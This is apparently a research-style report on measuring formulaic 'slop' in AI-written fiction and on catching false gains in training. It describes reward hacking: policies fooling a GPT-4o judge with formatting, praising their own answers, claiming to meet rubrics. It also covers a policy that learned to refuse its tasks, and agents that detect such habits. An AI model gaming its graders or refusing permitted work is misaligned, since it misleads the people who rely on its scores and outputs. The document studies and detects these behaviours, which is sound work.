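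### Building a slop fingerprint

The basic measure is the over-representation ratio. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, write it as

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where *p* is a pattern and the two *f*s are its frequencies in model text and human text. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the pattern as often as people do, and a ratio of 50 means that it does so fifty times as often.

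To profile a model, Paech and colleagues have it write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts collected on Reddit. They then count the words, pairs of words (bigrams) and runs of three words (trigrams). They leave stopwords (very common words such as "the", "her" and "against") out of the bigrams and trigrams, so "her heart hammered against her ribs" and "his heart hammered in his ribs" both count as "heart hammered ribs".

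The human frequencies come from two places. For single words, Paech and colleagues use wordfreq, a database of how often words occur in English of many kinds. For phrases, they use stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works. They divide one frequency by the other for each pattern and sort the results. The top of the list is the model's slop fingerprint. These are some of the highest ratios for gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google:

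| Pattern | Kind | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | Single word | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | Single word | 3,833 |
| shimmered | Single word | 2,882 |
| stammered | Single word | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | Run of three | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | Run of three | 731 |
| said voice devoid | Run of three | 693 |
| felt profound sense | Run of three | 550 |

Two other open models, from Mistral and Meta, had similar ratios. But the overused phrases differ between model families, so a list made from one family's stories will miss some of another's.

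The ratio measures how unusual a habit is, not how often a reader meets it. Suppose people write "heart hammered ribs" once in 10 million words. A model with a ratio of 1,192 would write it once in about 8,400 words, or in roughly one 1,000-word story out of eight. Paech and colleagues also counted sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which some models used only 6.3 times as often as people do. If people use that form once in 2,000 words, those models use it once in about 320, or about three times per story. Readers would complain about this form rather than the phrase, even though its ratio is much lower.

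Counting every use of a word also inflates the totals for names, because a single story about Elara may use the name thirty times. Hamilton and Mimno avoided this by counting how many stories contained each word.

The ratios also depend on which human text is used for comparison. Characters in novels stammer much more often than people in news reports, so a human novelist would also get a high ratio for "stammered" relative to general English. Some of the 2,043 probably reflects this difference between fiction and other writing. The phrase ratios have less of this problem because their baseline includes fiction, though many Project Gutenberg books are at least a century old and won't contain the clichés of recent novels.

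### When the human count is close to zero

A ratio becomes unstable when very few human writers have used the phrase. Suppose a model writes a phrase 240 times in 2 million words, or 120 times per million, and the human corpus has 40 million words.

| Uses in the human corpus | Uses per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 12 |
| 40 | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 1,600 |
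| 1 | 0.025 | 4,800 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

Losing one use out of 400 raises the ratio from 12 to 12.03, while losing one out of four raises it from 1,200 to 1,600. If the phrase averages four uses in corpora of this size, a single corpus will often contain two or six by chance, which could make the ratio 2,400 or 800 without any change in the model.

The ratio for "Elara" must depend on a very low frequency in human writing. Even if the name made up one in every 1,000 words of the model's fiction, its human frequency would be about one in 85 million. Adding a single fantasy novel with a heroine called Elara to the human corpus could lower the ratio several-fold. The model clearly overuses the name, but the ratio is far less precise than its five digits suggest.

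The count in the model's text can also be tiny. In the sample output from skills.sh's *Slop Score Analysis* (2026), the documentation for a small text-checking script, the trigram "story it's epic" has a ratio of 3,058.81 but occurs only three times.

One fix is to add a small constant to both counts so that every ratio is finite. But when a phrase has no human uses, the ratio depends heavily on the constant chosen. In the example above, adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of about 4,800, and adding 0.1 gives about 48,000. It seems safer to set a minimum number of uses and print the raw counts beside the ratio.

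### From a list to a score

A fingerprint describes one model, so a developer needs a shared list to compare several. Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* describes making one by merging the fingerprints of several models, removing words common in English, and keeping the words and phrases that the models overuse most consistently.

EQ-Bench, Paech's group of public leaderboards, scores texts against a list of this kind, with higher scores meaning more slop. *Output-Space Search* (2026), which uses the score to measure how formulaic stories are, reports that it is weighted 60% for listed words, 25% for "not X, but Y" constructions and 15% for listed trigrams. A program finds the constructions by searching for a pattern of words, then checks the parts of speech.

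As with any weighted sum, very different texts can get the same score. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 100. A story with 40 for words, 80 for constructions and 20 for trigrams scores 24 + 20 + 3, or 47. A story with 70, 10 and 15 scores 42 + 2.5 + 2.25, or 46.75. The first would annoy a reader with its constant contrasts and the second with its vocabulary.

EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard shows a slop column beside scores from a model judge. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes EQ-Bench's explanations, describes a separate repetition column for how much a model repeats words and phrases across its answers to the benchmark's 32 prompts, each of which it answers three times. The two columns can disagree. The policy that Baldo and colleagues trained put "galactic" in nearly every story, so it would do badly on repetition, but the word would not hurt its slop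 score unless it were on the list of slop words.

The guide also mentions that the judge may favor phrases typical of language models, and that the benchmark doesn't correct for this. If so, a stock phrase could raise a model's main score while worsening its slop score.

The weights are public, so anyone can check or criticise them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a critical review, describes both EQ-Bench measures as a transparent starting point but warns that they would need separate validation for conversation and for Chinese text.

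### What happened when researchers ranked 18 models

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether slop scores can rank models. Its 112 tasks consist of 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. Eighteen current models did each task up to ten times, producing 19,928 outputs. None of the tasks is a short story, so the results are relevant to fiction mainly as evidence about the method.

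| Axis | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Running over the requested word count | 35% |
| Openers | Starting many answers to one task with the same five words | 30% |
| Rhythm | Paragraphs more even in length than in human text | 20% |
| Stock constructions | Using 16 listed kinds more often than people do | 15% |

The opener axis needs no human text and would carry over to fiction most easily. If *p* is the share of a model's *N* answers that begin with its most common opener, the score is

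$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

The score subtracts 0.1 because even a model that never repeats an opener uses its "most common" one in one answer out of ten. If six answers out of ten begin alike, the score is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 56 out of 100. Mistral Large scored 91.2, meaning about nine in ten of its answers to a typical task began with the same five words. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24.8, or about three in ten.

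Overall, Mistral Large had the most slop, at 40.6, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the least, at 21.1. To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks, Roongta and colleagues recalculated it 500 times with tasks drawn at random from the original set. Only Mistral Large held the same rank across the 95% interval. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 8th to 18th. They also tried 500 other sets of weights, and none gave the same order for all 18 models.

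DeepSeek V4 Pro's wide range comes partly from three answers of more than 2,100 words each to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. These raised its length score to 19.2, the worst of any model, although its typical answer was well within the limit. If Roongta and colleagues had capped the penalty for each answer, the model would have scored 8.3.

Roongta and colleagues considered a fifth axis, for lexical diversity, on the assumption that slop uses a narrower vocabulary. They tried MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text can run before its share of different words falls below a set level. All 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing, and the researchers dropped the axis. In emails, where the lengths were most comparable, the models averaged between 107.3 and 149.8, and the people averaged 101.5.

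A likely reason is that MTLD measures repetition within a text, while much of what readers call slop is repetition between texts. A story in which Elara's voice trembles, her heart hammers and the air shimmers can have a varied vocabulary even if the next story uses the same phrases. Mistral Large fits this explanation, since it was about average for diversity but by far the worst for openers.

Most of the old markers also no longer distinguished models from people. In every kind of writing, the median model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. "Not X, but Y" was above the human rate only in essays. Models still used em dashes far more often than people, but Roongta and colleagues point out that the human texts, some of them old office emails and tweets, contain almost none, and that this may reflect typing habits.

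Models develop new verbal habits over time, so a list of overused phrases compiled from one year's models can miss those of the next year's models and give them a clean score. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison released a tool that marks phrases such as "sit with that" and chains of the form "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". Willison (2026) says in *LLM cliché highlighter* that he had grown tired of reading articles full of them.

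It is also unclear whether the SlopBench score matches what readers dislike. Visitors to a website compared pairs of outputs and chose the sloppier one, and the ratings based on their votes showed almost no correlation with the score (−0.07). This is weak evidence against the score because the votes were noisy. When Roongta and colleagues simulated voting on 18 equally sloppy models, the simulated ratings spread out nearly as widely as the real ones.

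All three work at Slashy, a company that sells an AI email program and chooses models from other developers to run it. They disclose this and have released the outputs and the scoring code. They say they set the weights themselves, and that nothing in the public record can prove they did so before seeing the results.

### Do people agree on what slop is?

A count can't match readers' judgements closely if the readers disagree. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* began with definitions of slop from 19 people in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy. The researchers sorted the faults these people described into seven kinds.

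| Theme | Faults |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Little content for the length; irrelevance |
| Information quality | Factual errors; bias |
| Style quality | Repetitive or formulaic structure; incoherence; unsuitable tone |

Nine people mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned repetition and two mentioned formulaic writing. Counting phrases addresses only the last two.

Three professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop, then highlighted its faults. They largely agreed on where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's.

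The editors did not agree about which articles were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. On average, the editors called 36% of articles slop. Two people who each gave that label to 36% of articles at random would agree on 54% of them (0.36² + 0.64²), and the editors agreed about as often. A second statistic, designed for labels that apply to far more or far fewer than half of the items, was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21.

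The editors could notice the same clumsy paragraph and disagree about whether it spoiled the article. Still, the more passages they highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to have called it slop. The best predictor of that label was irrelevance, which no phrase list can detect.

The researchers also tried to predict the label automatically. Their best predictor used sentence structure but not vocabulary. Given one text with the label and one without, it would pick the labeled one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Language models given the editors' own guide did no better. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, and its agreement with the editors was close to chance. When prompted to check for one fault at a time, it flagged at least one in 80% of news articles, compared with 82% for the editors, but its highlights covered on average 3% of the text that the editors had marked.

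Articles and search answers exist to inform, so irrelevance is fairly easy to recognise in them. A digression can be the best part of a story, so fiction editors might well agree even less about what is irrelevant.

### What counting can't see

A phrase count can't show whether a sentence makes sense. Heilig's sentence about an eschaton pooling in a void would pass any list that didn't happen to include its words, because its images are empty but unfamiliar. Heilig couldn't make sense of GPT-5's metaphors, yet the model ranks second, with 92%, on NC-Bench's *AI-isms*, a leaderboard that scores 118 models on avoiding the mannerisms of AI writing. The score and Heilig's criticism could both be right, since a metaphor can avoid those mannerisms and still make no sense.

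Repeated plots are also invisible if the words change:

> A lighthouse keeper finds his dead wife's letters, reads them in a single night and relights the lamp at dawn.

> A watchmaker discovers her late father's recordings, plays them all winter and restarts the town clock in spring.

These summaries share almost no words except grammatical ones, but they describe the same basic plot, and someone who read ten such stories would soon tire of it. A program could compare the plots only if something first identified them, probably another language model, which would make errors of its own.

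Measures that match exact wording also miss near-synonyms. "Her pulse drummed against her breastbone" is the same cliché as "her heart hammered against her ribs", but it contains none of the listed words. SlopBench's opener axis counts "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which models evaded word bans by making small spelling changes or using closely related forms.

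Counting also produces false positives. An essay about tapestries needs the word "tapestry", and an author may give a character clichés to make the reader wince. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends reporting unwarranted uses separately from all matches, but someone has to decide which uses are unwarranted.

### When the slop score becomes the reward

The first problem with subtracting a slop score from the judge's score during training is that it penalizes even a single use of a listed phrase, because GRPO rewards drafts one at a time. One "hammering heart" in a story is harmless, and the habit is visible only across hundreds of stories.

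Suppose a policy writes four equally good drafts, each with a frightened heroine. Each draft is worth 6 points, and using a listed phrase lowers its score by one point.

| Draft | How it describes her fear | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her heart hammered against her ribs (listed) | 5 | −1.73 |
| 2 | Her pulse drummed against her breastbone | 6 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Her pulse drummed against her breastbone | 6 | +0.58 |
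| 4 | She counted the stairs again | 6 | +0.58 |

The update makes the listed phrase less likely, as the developer intended. It also reinforces the drumming pulse in two drafts and the counted stairs in only one. The reward doesn't favour the fresher sentence, so the policy will tend to move towards whichever unlisted alternative it already writes most often, which is likely to be the nearest cliché. One trick replaced another in a similar way in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but here the developer has suppressed the first trick deliberately.

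SlopBench's axes would be just as easy to satisfy. A policy could lower its opener score from 91 to zero by changing one of the first five words in each answer, and its length score to zero by stopping exactly at the limit.

Some people already optimise against slop scores on a small scale. *On Slop*, an essay on LessWrong, describes revising a text repeatedly against model graders, some of which each look for one kind of fault. After six rounds, the slop score is usually at or near zero. The author calls one of the graders "still hackable" and avoids optimising hard against it. The essay recommends moving a method that improves the score into training only if the method can survive real optimisation pressure. Six rounds of revision are a mild test compared with a training run of several hundred steps.

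A slop score of zero may be the wrong target. The skills.sh documentation puts human writing at about 10 on its own slop score and GPT-4o in the upper 40s. People use some of the listed phrases too, so a policy that never uses them has learned to avoid the list rather than to write as people do.

Combining a penalty for overused phrases with a language-model judge could be worse than using either alone. If the judge overrates ornate prose and the penalty covers only a list of familiar ornate phrases, the highest reward goes to ornate phrases that aren't on the list. Strange images would then score higher than stock ones, even if they made no sense. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from the two rewards.

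A developer can catch part of the problem by making a new fingerprint from the trained policy's stories instead of checking them against the old list. If the policy has replaced "hammering heart" with "drumming pulse", the new phrase will appear near the top of the new fingerprint. This method still misses empty images that differ from story to story, because each occurs only once.

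## How do people notice that a rising score is false?

Developers can tell from a new fingerprint that a policy has picked up a phrase, but they can't tell from the training reward. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the end. In the two runs with the weak judge, the reference judges' score had peaked midway. In those two runs, a developer who waited for the reward to fall would have kept training a policy that had stopped improving. Developers therefore regularly compare the reward with things that training doesn't optimise, such as phrase counts, a held-out judge, other benchmarks and their own reading.

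### What to track beside the reward

The easiest check is to have a program compute text statistics for every batch, such as average length and the share of drafts containing each suspect phrase. *Autorubric* (2026), which trained a model on rubric scores, tracked length, KL divergence, formatting and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are. Length did not rise steadily, but *Autorubric* warns that these figures can't rule out other kinds of false gain.

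A program can also count the prompts for which every answer gets full marks. The policy in *OPD Before RL* had learned to claim that its answers met the rubric, and Wang and colleagues found that after 600 steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. Either those answers were all excellent, or the judge could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The policy's reasoning is also worth searching, even if the judge scores only the story. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on story scores alone, the share of its reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

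A held-out judge is more expensive to run. In Yang and colleagues' protocol, the policy answers a separate set of questions every 20 steps, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the answers. A gap between the two scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. Suppose the training judge's average goes from 6 to 7 to 8 while the held-out judge's goes from 5 to 5.9 to 5.7. The initial gap of one point is harmless, but its growth to 2.3 points is a warning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to check answers to 1,000 mathematics questions at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and found that the two scores diverged after about 450 iterations.

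Held-out judges of fiction are less reliable. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found that the best ready-made judge they tested on LitBench, their story benchmark, agreed with human preferences only 73% of the time. That can be enough to detect a decline if the errors are random. Suppose a later policy's stories are worse than an earlier policy's in 70% of pairs. A judge that is right 73% of the time will prefer the earlier policy in about 59% of all pairs (0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27). If the two policies were equally good, the result over 400 pairs would rarely be more than five points from 50%, so the decline would show. But more pairs won't help if the policy's new habit also fools the held-out judge.

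Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, then measure how much less likely it is to produce those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, this measure followed the reference judges' score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The measure can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out.

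People may also notice that benchmarks that normally move together have diverged. *RLMR* (2025), a project on creative writing, trained a policy against a writing reward model alone. The policy's writing score rose from 6.14 to 6.35, but its scores on two tests of instruction following fell from 74.78% to 68.42% and from 83.36% to 80.41%. In a human evaluation of 200 samples, this policy also had lower satisfaction rates for content and for following instructions than policies trained with mixed rewards. Diverging scores don't show which benchmark is right, so they are a reason to read the output. WritingBench, for example, gave its highest score to a policy whose replies were partly unreadable.

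### How many stories to read

Reading 100 answers was what exposed the policy that had learned to refuse its tasks. That habit was in every answer, so five would have been enough. Rarer habits need larger samples. If a habit appears in a share *p* of stories, a random sample of *n* stories contains it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and at least twice with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

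For a habit in 5% of stories, this gives:

| Stories read | At least one sighting | At least two sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 81% |
| 93 | 99% | 95% |

A reader who finds no sign of a habit in 20 stories can't conclude that it is rare, since a habit that appears in 14% of stories would be absent from a sample that size about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of seeing a habit at least once, the reader needs about 3/*p* stories, where *p* is the fraction of stories that contain it, or 300 stories for a habit in 1% of them.

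A single output is rarely enough to reveal the problem. A story that ends with an old man winding his late wife's clock may be a good story, and someone who reads only that one can't tell that thirty others end the same way. Baldo and colleagues make this point about replies that open with "Okay". One such reply is harmless, but in their counselling experiment the share of replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar tic, which the company began counting only after users complained about the model's manner and a researcher had a hunch about certain words.

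Small samples can work if someone takes them often. In another run, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 stories every five training steps, two from each of 16 prompts, and report a habit only if it appeared under at least two prompts. If the model notices every repetition, it has a 47% chance of reporting a habit found in 5% of stories in a single reading, and a 96% chance of reporting it at least once in five readings.

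The model listed 15 habits in 200 steps. They included an opponent who converts after one short speech, an epilogue that repeats the theme, and a twist that turns the hero's guilty act into a secret rescue. A phrase count would miss these. The model also listed documents inserted into the narrative, which many good novels contain, so a person should review such a list before acting on it.

### Which stories to read

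The arithmetic assumes that the stories are independent. Twenty drafts for one prompt about a lighthouse will all have a lighthouse, and they are little evidence of what the policy does on other prompts. A reader looking for tics should take one story from each of many unrelated prompts and read them in one sitting. Laying all the openings side by side, then all the endings, makes repetition easier to see, and one-line summaries make repeated plots easier to see. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint helps show whether the writing has changed.

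Sampling drafts by score also helps. Suppose 5% of drafts have a habit, and the judge scores it highly enough to put all of them in the top quarter. The habit then appears in 20% of the top quarter, and a random sample of 20 drafts from that quarter has a 93% chance of including at least two examples, compared with 26% for a sample from all drafts. The reader still needs some low-scoring drafts for comparison, because a habit that is just as common there is probably not what the judge is rewarding.

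### A score that jumped from 5% to 95%

Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a false gain that turned up by accident. Su was comparing four models under four mixtures of rewards on factual questions, which had reference answers to check against. In one of the 16 runs, the small model Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with GPT-4o as judge. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then jumped to about 95%, which happened in no other run.

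The SimpleQA questions were new to the policy, but GPT-4o graded the answers, as it had during training. A benchmark score can therefore rise along with a false reward when the same judge produces both, even if the questions are new.

Su first had a program search each answer for the reference answer. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference, and 85% of those marked correct lacked it. (Su's summary mistakenly gives 6.7% as the share of marked-correct answers that contained it.) Su doesn't explain why this sample scored 31.3% when the training curve had reached 95%. Whatever the reason, the policy had learned no new facts, since 8.0% of the untrained model's answers contained the reference.

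Next, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The results stayed between 32% and 34%, which ruled out chance variation in the grading. Reading the answers then showed that the cause was a formatting style with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. On HotpotQA, 55% of the policy's answers had such a section, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

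To test whether the style alone raised scores, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the answers without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a second model did the reformatting. The policy that already used the style scored slightly lower in three of four such comparisons and ten points higher in the fourth. Su does not report a reference search for the reformatted answers, so the reformatting models may have corrected some of them.

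Su later replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since. The problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the original instructions, so the new prompt may not be the reason it hasn't recurred.

A developer of story models could repeat everything here except the search for reference answers. Instead, readers could compare drafts with and without the suspect feature, as with the closing compliment.

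### An agent that reads the training log

In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues made a judge prefer certain habits. They knew roughly at which training step each habit had taken hold, so they could test automatic detection. They built an agent, a language model that can use tools, to find that step from the training log. The agent sees each answer with its prompt, rubric, step number and overall reward, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It reads samples, forms a hypothesis about a habit, writes programs to count it, and narrows down when it began.

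The table gives the estimates from its runs on the model Qwen3.5-plus. The range covers the onsets Wang and colleagues got with different thresholds.

| Planted habit | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Agent's name for the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Commentary on the answer |
| Favoured words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Wordiness and "empower" spam |
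| Three-part layout, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | Format template |
| Favoured phrase, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Length inflation |
| Warm closing, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Padding with commentary |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise |

Four estimates fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The largest distance from the reference onset was 82 steps, for the layout, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define.

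The agent was less reliable at naming the hacks it found. It labelled the favoured phrase as length inflation, although its evidence included the phrase itself. When it ran on another model, it dated the start of self-praise on health questions to within one step but labelled it a format template. A developer who acted on that label would fix the wrong thing. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

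Simpler monitors did much worse. They judged three answers at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Seeing the reward didn't help them. An exploratory version of the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the favoured words to step 631 instead of 116, because the habit was obvious there.

Wang and colleagues recommend that human auditors find a suspect habit, count it at widely spaced checkpoints, then read closely around the point where the count rises. The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could use it to choose which checkpoints people should read.

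### What human readers miss

Reading the stories is slow. At 250 words a minute, a person needs four hours to read 60 stories of 1,000 words, and 80 hours to do this at 20 checkpoints. Attention is likely to fade well before then, so a reader may miss a habit in the fiftieth story that they would have caught in the fifth. Reading only the first and last hundred words of each story cuts the time to less than an hour per checkpoint, but misses most of the plot.

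People are much better at confirming that a text has a specific habit than at judging whether it is bad. Five of the CHERRL researchers labelled 120 answers for a predefined habit, without knowing which training step each came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least four agreed on 101. The copy-editors who judged whether whole articles were slop agreed about as often as they would have by chance. But the researchers' agreement doesn't show that they would have noticed the habit without being told what to look for.

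A developer who reads stories from every checkpoint may get used to the style as it changes. To keep a fixed point of comparison, the developer can mix in unlabeled stories from the starting model and from human writers. It also helps to bring in someone who hasn't read the earlier batches.

Readers may notice that something is wrong without being able to say what it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the review of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. Automatic evaluations and small user trials looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company now considers this a mistake. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that such a review involves hundreds of signals, which makes a vague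 unease easy to overrule. GPT-4o is a general chatbot, but complaints about a story model's prose could be just as vague. A developer could decide before training how many such complaints will pause a run.

A false score is harder to notice when readers share the judge's taste. If both favor lush description, the readers will approve the same stories as the judge, and a larger sample will only increase confidence in the score.

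## Why do different models share the same stylistic habits?

The best-documented verbal tic in a commercial model is ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins in its metaphors. In an April 2026 account, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward and explained how it spread far beyond the setting where the company had rewarded it. Habits shared by models from different companies are harder to explain because several causes could produce them.

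### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" became 52% more common. These increases didn't look alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI noticed that most of the goblins appeared in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. For that personality, OpenAI had instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

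This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it.

The instructions explain part of that difference, since a model told to be playful will use more playful images. OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the effect, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model computed this reward or how much higher it was, though even a small bonus can spread a habit.

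OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but as training went on, creature words also became more common without them, and by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy answers, they might also triple from 0.04% to 0.12% of other answers. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

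### How a tic reaches the next model

Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce them. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning data, and a model trained on that data mentions goblins even more readily.

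Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and reinforcement learning doubles that to 2%. If the next model learns from those answers, it starts at about 2%, and the same reward could take it to 4%. Removing the reward before the new model's reinforcement learning would stop the growth but leave that model at about 2%.

Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with the new model.

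OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins and similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

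The evidence that the reward spread the goblin habit is strong but observational. OpenAI examined past training and reports no second run without the Nerdy reward. Such a run would also show how much of the habit had other causes, since OpenAI says it may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How alike are different models?

Paech and colleagues compared the slop fingerprints of 67 models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them. "Voice barely whisper" ("voice barely above a whisper" with stopwords removed) was among the 40 most overused trigrams for 68.7%.

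Other widely shared words, such as "muttered" and "nodded", are common in fiction, so the phrases are better evidence of similarity. Only two trigrams appeared on more than half of the lists.

Paech and colleagues also ranked each model's most overused words and phrases, then grouped models with similar rankings. Models from the same family tended to fall into the same group, and patterns of overuse differed between families. So models don't all sound alike, even though most may share a few phrases.

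Other comparisons disagree about how much a model's family matters. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that models from one family tend to cluster by their linguistic features. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compared the wording of explanations of statistics questions, found that average similarity was only slightly higher for models from the same developer (0.509) than for models from different ones (0.481). In texts containing health misinformation, *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that a model's generation (2024 or 2026) predicted its style better than its family did.

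Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, make a much stronger claim of similarity. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Random pairs of answers had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

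Much of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to group the answers to each request by main idea. Pairs of answers with different main ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

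Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

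Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated what models say from how they say it. They gave 18 models 279 requests and measured the distance between answers in 25 ways. For each measure, they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between random answers, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between different models' answers to one request, and $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between one model's repeated answers to it. A value of 1 means that different models are as alike as one model's repeated answers, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers.

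| What the measure compares | N |
|---|---|
| Overall content (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Stock openings | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.101 |

Different models gave answers with similar content but different phrasing, and their opening and closing formulas had little in common. Qiu and colleagues also measured change over time in the five model families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. Models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but they grew less similar to one another on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that changed significantly. Most of these models were fairly small, and the requests covered much more than fiction.

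### Learning from the same text

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the models could pick up the same clichés before they receive any feedback. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested overused "However" at the start of sentences, by 332% on average. At least one was a Pythia model, which had learned only by predicting text, so feedback training can't fully explain the habit.

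Shared text doesn't explain why models rely so heavily on a few choices, though. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Each version wrote 16 stories per prompt. The researchers estimated that the version that had only learned to predict text produced 6.9 meaningfully different stories, while the two versions that had gone through every later stage produced about 2.6 each. The later versions used a more varied vocabulary, but their stories were much more alike in meaning.

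### Learning from other models' writing

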